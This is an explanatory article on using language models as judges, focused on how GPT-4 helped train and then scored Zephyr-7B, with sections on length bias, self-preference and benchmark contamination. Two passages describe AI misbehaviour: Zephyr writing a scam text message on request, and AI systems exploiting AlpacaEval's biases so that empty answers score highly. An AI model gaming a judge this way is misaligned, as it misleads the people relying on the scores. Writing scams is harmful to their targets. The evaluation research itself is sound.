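Models have become much better at recognising correct answers, but they agree with the MT-Bench voters no more often than GPT-4 did in 2023. This is probably because the voters disagree among themselves. Pairs of voters agreed only 81 per cent of the time, so even an excellent judge can't agree with all of them.

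Norman and colleagues also reported kappas of 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench and argued that raw agreement greatly exaggerates how good the judges are. Correcting for chance explains only part of the gap between the two measures, since 85 per cent agreement would give a kappa of 0.70 if chance agreement were 50 per cent. Another part comes from ties, which the agreement rates leave out and the kappas apparently include.

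Position bias has shrunk in the best judges. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts on about 4 per cent of MT-Bench pairs when the two answers swapped places, and GPT-5.4 did so on 11 per cent. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, changed its verdict on 19 per cent, even though it gave almost identical verdicts when the researchers repeated the same prompt. The researchers had turned off or limited the models' built-in reasoning, so these judges might do better in normal use.

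A developer can't tell from any of these averages whether a model is good enough for a particular job. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a direct test. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 examples. For each person in turn, the test checks, example by example, whether the model's label or that person's label fits better with the remaining people's labels. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people, with a small allowance in its favour because it costs less.

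At least one model passed the test on nine of the ten datasets that Calderon and colleagues tried. But they tried six models with four prompting methods and needed only one to pass, so a developer who picks one model and one prompt in advance should expect a lower pass rate. *AltRA-Test* (2026) extends the test to data in which different people label different examples. Models passed in about half of its real-world trials, and the result depended mainly on the task. The test often needed only about 100 examples, so a developer can check a judge for a tiny fraction of what H4 spent on its 20,000 rated dialogues.

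## Zephyr, its GPT-4-judged scores and the criticism

Four months after warning about using GPT-4 as a judge, H4 released Zephyr-7B, a chat model whose main results were scores given by GPT-4. GPT-4 had also rated the answers used to train Zephyr. Tunstall and colleagues presented this as an advantage because their method needed no human labels and only a few hours of training on 16 GPUs.

### GPT-4's part in the training

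H4 started with Mistral 7B, an openly available pre-trained model with seven billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on UltraChat, a set of 1.47 million conversations written by GPT-3.5. H4 first used all of them, which produced a chatbot that misused capital letters and began answers with phrases like "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. H4 then corrected the capitalization and kept only about 200,000 of the conversations.

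The second stage used UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts, each with four answers from a range of models. GPT-4 had rated every answer on criteria such as helpfulness and honesty. For each prompt, H4 took the answer with the highest average rating and paired it with one of the other three, picked at random. The team chose randomly instead of always using the lowest-rated answer because it wanted more variety and a harder task.

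H4 trained the chatbot on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, while limiting how far the chatbot drifts from its first-stage version.

The quality of GPT-4's ratings therefore matters. *UltraFeedback* (2023), the paper behind the dataset, acknowledges that the method assumes GPT-4 can imitate human annotators. According to *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), people agreed with the ratings 59 to 68 per cent of the time, and many of the answers were nearly tied. This is similar to how often people in the LMSYS study agreed with each other, which was 63 per cent of the time when ties counted.

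The ratings also favour helpfulness over safety. *Helpful or Safe?* reports a test of reward models on 500 UltraFeedback pairs. Two general-purpose models chose the same answer as the dataset about 73 and 75 per cent of the time, but a model trained to score safety did so only 45 per cent of the time. Tunstall and colleagues said their work addressed helpfulness and not safety. In one of their examples, Zephyr writes a scam text message on request, then adds a disclaimer.

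### The scores GPT-4 gave

GPT-4 judged Zephyr's answers on both of its main benchmarks. On MT-Bench, it scores each answer separately from 1 to 10, so it can't favour the first of two answers. On AlpacaEval, it compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and the model's score is the percentage of comparisons it wins.

The table sets these scores beside the ratings that LMSYS published in December 2023, which came from human votes in Chatbot Arena.

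| Model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.94 | 89.37% | 1112 |
| WizardLM 70B | 7.71 | – | 1096 |
| Zephyr 7B | 7.34 | 90.60% | 1045 |
| Vicuna 33B | 7.12 | 88.99% | 1093 |
| Llama-2-Chat 70B | 6.86 | 92.66% | 1069 |

The headline claim was that Zephyr beat Llama-2-Chat 70B on MT-Bench. Llama-2-Chat had ten times as many parameters as Zephyr, and Meta had trained it with a large amount of human feedback. Llama-2-Chat scored higher on AlpacaEval, but only by about 17 prompts out of 805, which is within the margin of error.

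The paper gives no margin of error for its MT-Bench scores, though chance can affect them a lot because the test has only 80 questions. H4 also used MT-Bench to compare several training lengths and chose the best-scoring combination for the final model. Choosing a model with the same test used to evaluate it tends to inflate its score slightly.

Tunstall and colleagues measured the effect of preference training by comparing versions of the model with and without it. One pass through the UltraFeedback pairs raised the MT-Bench score from 6.64 to 7.00, but the AlpacaEval score rose only from 85.65 to 86.07 per cent, a gain of about three prompts. The released model made three passes, which accounts for its higher scores.

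After the first pass, the model could pick out the preferred answer in almost every training pair, which is normally a sign that a model is memorising its data. Its benchmark scores still kept rising with the extra passes. The memorising may have been harmless, or the benchmarks may not have detected the harm.

Zephyr was much worse than the leading commercial models at maths and coding. Even an example that the paper uses to demonstrate Zephyr's maths ability contains a mistake. A company invests $8,000 in the first year and halves its investment each year after that, and Zephyr is asked how much the company invests in the third year. It correctly answers $2,000, but adds without being asked that the three-year total is $12,000, when it is $14,000.

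Tunstall and colleagues named their reliance on GPT-4 as the study's main limitation. They wrote that GPT-4 is "known to be biased towards models distilled from it" and towards wordy answers that may be wrong. H4 had raised much the same worries in June, but the team still put the MT-Bench result in the abstract.

### What human voters preferred

Chatbot Arena's voters preferred Llama-2-Chat to Zephyr, although Zephyr scored higher on MT-Bench. Each model had more than 8,000 votes, so the 24-point rating gap is unlikely to be chance. But the gap is small, implying that Llama would win only about 53 per cent of the time, so Zephyr did very well for a model a tenth of Llama's size.

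The other models in the table make Zephyr's MT-Bench score look more suspicious. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena rank the other four in the same order, but Zephyr is third on MT-Bench and last on Chatbot Arena. Its Arena rating implies that voters would choose Vicuna 33B over it about 57 per cent of the time, although Zephyr scored higher on both benchmarks judged by GPT-4.

A bias towards models trained on OpenAI's answers doesn't easily explain this, because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT conversations too. Unlike Vicuna, Zephyr was also trained on GPT-4's ratings, so it may have learned to produce answers that GPT-4 rates highly. Alternatively, the Arena's visitors may have asked harder questions. Tunstall and colleagues cautioned that AlpacaEval's prompts might not represent real or advanced use, and a weakness in coding would matter more on a site with many technical users.

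A model trained on GPT-4's ratings could still be rated highly by people. Tülu 2 DPO 70B, which was also trained on UltraFeedback, was the highest-rated open model in the Arena that December, with 1105 points, though its size surely helped.

AlpacaEval was worse than MT-Bench at ordering the models in the table. It put Llama-2-Chat and Zephyr above GPT-3.5 Turbo, which voters preferred to both. All four scored models beat the old baseline roughly nine times in ten, so the benchmark had little room to separate them.

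### Longer answers and higher scores

H4 had suspected that GPT-4 undervalued short answers. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) found strong evidence that AlpacaEval scores were linked to answer length. They trained copies of the same 13-billion-parameter model, each on one of a dozen datasets or one of two mixtures of them. The copies' win rates correlated at 0.96 with the average number of distinct tokens in their answers.

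Two of the datasets help to separate the effect of length from a preference for OpenAI's style. Volunteers wrote the OpenAssistant answers, which average 213 tokens, while an OpenAI model wrote the Alpaca answers, which average 65. The model trained on OpenAssistant won 58 per cent of its AlpacaEval comparisons, against 22 per cent for the one trained on Alpaca. The datasets differ in other ways, but if GPT-4 mainly rewarded the style of OpenAI's models, the model trained on Alpaca should have scored higher.

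Longer answers can be better, and the researchers did not think GPT-4 was judging answers by length alone. They asked 18 experts to judge answers to 332 prompts, and the results mostly agreed with GPT-4's. The exception was a comparison between a 7-billion-parameter model trained partly on OpenAI's answers and a 65-billion-parameter model trained only on human-written data. The smaller model had the higher AlpacaEval win rate, 49 per cent against 43, but the experts found the larger model's answers acceptable more often.

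Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, tried to remove the effect of length statistically. By then, AlpacaEval used GPT-4 Turbo as both the judge and the baseline. They fitted a formula that predicts the judge's choice from three terms:

P(judge prefers the model) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(quality + length + prompt)))

The quality term reflects how good the model is compared with the baseline. The length term depends on how much longer the model's answer is, with diminishing returns, and the prompt term allows for some prompts being harder than others. After fitting the formula, they set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate to estimate how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

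Suppose a model is as good as the baseline but writes longer answers, which adds 0.6 to the total. Its raw win rate will be about 65 per cent. Removing the length term lowers the rate to 50 per cent, the correct figure for two equally good models.

Before the correction, GPT-4 Turbo beat its own ordinary answers 64 per cent of the time when told to answer in as much detail as possible, and 23 per cent when told to be concise. After the correction, the figures were 52 and 42 per cent. Open models trained on preferences tended to drop down the leaderboard, which suggests that some of their earlier success came from writing longer answers.

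The corrected rankings also matched human votes better. Their rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Both correlations are high partly because the models ranged from very weak to very strong.

A fair judge may not need to ignore length completely. Hu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, found that long answers do better because they contain more information, which is often what a user wants. They recommended comparing each answer with a reference answer of similar length. This avoids estimating how answers would have compared at equal length, but requires reference answers of several lengths.

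None of this settles how much length helped Zephyr, because the paper doesn't report how long its answers were.

### When the teacher is also the judge

A model trained with feedback from the same model that later judges it may learn to produce answers that score well with that judge. Li and colleagues tested a setup close to Zephyr's. Besides training models directly on a judge's own answers, they trained a Mistral 7B model first on human-written conversations and then, using DPO, on GPT-4o's or Gemini 1.5 Flash's preferences between pairs of answers.

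The average bias in this version was 5.2 per cent, compared with 23.6 per cent for direct training on the judge's answers. If the two judges gave a model an average win rate of 50 per cent, the judge used to train it would give it about 52.6 per cent. Zephyr's first stage did use answers from an OpenAI model, but that model was older than the judge. When Li and colleagues used judges from the same families as the models that produced the training data, but from an older generation, the bias was only 2.8 per cent.

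These results suggest that Zephyr got a small advantage from its judge. But they come from one pair of teachers and one student size, and Zephyr's two sources of bias could have added up to a larger advantage.

The bias seems to depend largely on style. When Li and colleagues used another model to remove the answers' stylistic habits while keeping their meaning, the bias for students of GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent. The judges could not reliably identify their own students' answers, so testing whether a judge can do this would not reveal the bias.

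Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, questioned whether preference training was worthwhile at all. They found that much of its apparent benefit came from using a weak teacher model in the first stage of training. Popular first-stage datasets, including UltraChat, contain answers from GPT-3.5, while the preferences come from the stronger GPT-4. Preference training may therefore be compensating for weaker first-stage examples.

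To test this, they trained several models on GPT-3.5's answers and then on GPT-4's preferences. The second stage often raised AlpacaEval win rates by more than ten percentage points. But when they trained the same models only on GPT-4's answers, the results were as good or better. When GPT-4 had written the first-stage answers, adding its preferences made little difference, even though GPT-4 was also the AlpacaEval judge, which should have favoured the models trained on its preferences.

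H4 had tried something similar, training its first-stage model on the top-rated UltraFeedback answers as plain examples, and the MT-Bench score fell from 6.64 to 6.19. Those answers came from many models of varying quality, so the test doesn't show how training on GPT-4's own answers would have affected the score. Sharma and colleagues mainly criticize how Zephyr was trained, and its scores could be accurate even if a simpler method would have matched them.

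### Gaming and overlapping questions

Later research found that answers with no useful content can score highly on benchmarks judged by models. Dubois and colleagues also acknowledged that AI systems had exploited AlpacaEval's biases in ways that probably wouldn't have worked on people. A score alone is therefore weak evidence when nobody can inspect the model. H4 released Zephyr's weights, code and data so outsiders could test it, and the Arena votes show that people found its answers useful.

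Zephyr's training data included UltraFeedback, which contains questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark that checks whether models repeat common misconceptions. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023), which describes the Tülu 2 models, reported the overlap and left out TruthfulQA results for every model trained on UltraFeedback. Zephyr's paper included TruthfulQA results, with Zephyr scoring 57 against Llama-2-Chat's 45. Zephyr scored lower than Llama-2-Chat on the other three multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where it scored 61 against 70.

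The overlap between UltraFeedback and TruthfulQA may not have helped much. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), preference training on all of UltraFeedback raised Tülu 2's truthfulness score from 56.6 to 69.3. Training on only the 811 TruthfulQA prompts produced a score of 55.7, while training on 2,339 prompts from another source produced 60.8. Most of the improvement probably came from the rest of the dataset, though 811 examples may be too few to show an effect.

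The headline scores were less exposed to this problem. The UltraFeedback team searched for runs of 13 matching words or tokens shared with AlpacaEval and two other test sets, and removed 48 examples. They did not check most other benchmarks, and advised anyone using the data to do so. *Tulu 3* (2024), which Lambert co-wrote after leaving Hugging Face, describes a stricter routine. The Tulu 3 team looked for runs of eight matching tokens and flagged a dataset if it overlapped with more than 2 per cent of any test. They then dropped every dataset that overlapped with the tests they were saving for the final evaluation.

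### After MT-Bench and AlpacaEval

Hugging Face relied less on model judges when evaluating its later models. *SmolLM3* (2025) introduced a model with three billion parameters. Its model card gives results on eight benchmarks without extended reasoning, which the user davidlms listed in *Add model-index with instruction benchmark evaluations*. They cover maths, programming, science, following instructions, using tools and general knowledge, and one, MixEval Hard, is labelled "alignment". The eight don't include MT-Bench or AlpacaEval, and most have answers that a program can check.

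Hugging Face still supports the use of model judges. In the company's tutorial *Using LLM-as-a-judge for an automated and versatile evaluation*, Roucher recommends them for qualities that are hard to define precisely, such as whether an answer is repetitive or long-winded. Hugging Face's evaluation guidebook explains how to choose a judge and write its prompt, and includes a page called "Evaluating your evaluator". H4's 2023 study was an early attempt to evaluate a model judge.

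A benchmark can also be useful for one purpose and misleading for another. In *Panorama of LM evaluations*, Fourrier (2025), who co-wrote the Zephyr paper, distinguished developers, who want to find the best training method and check that nothing has got worse, from users, who want the best model for a particular job and need to tell hype from real quality. H4 had used MT-Bench for both purposes with Zephyr, first to compare training runs and then to advertise the best one. A judge's bias does less damage when comparing runs, as long as it affects every run about equally.

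Lambert was more sceptical. In *Evaluations*, a 2024 essay in the newsletter Interconnects, he argued for a "trust ceiling" on benchmarks that use models as judges until researchers better understood what the judges were doing. He thought AlpacaEval's length correction gave sensible rankings but could probably be gamed.

By 2026, Lambert was describing both benchmarks as part of a past "chat era". In *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, he dated that era from 2022 to 2023, when developers mostly wanted models to answer questions in a pleasing style. He argued that benchmarks reflect the training goals of their time and stop being useful once most models score near the top. Developers now test models on professional tasks, such as fixing software, that can take a human expert hours. Some of these tests still use models to grade the work.
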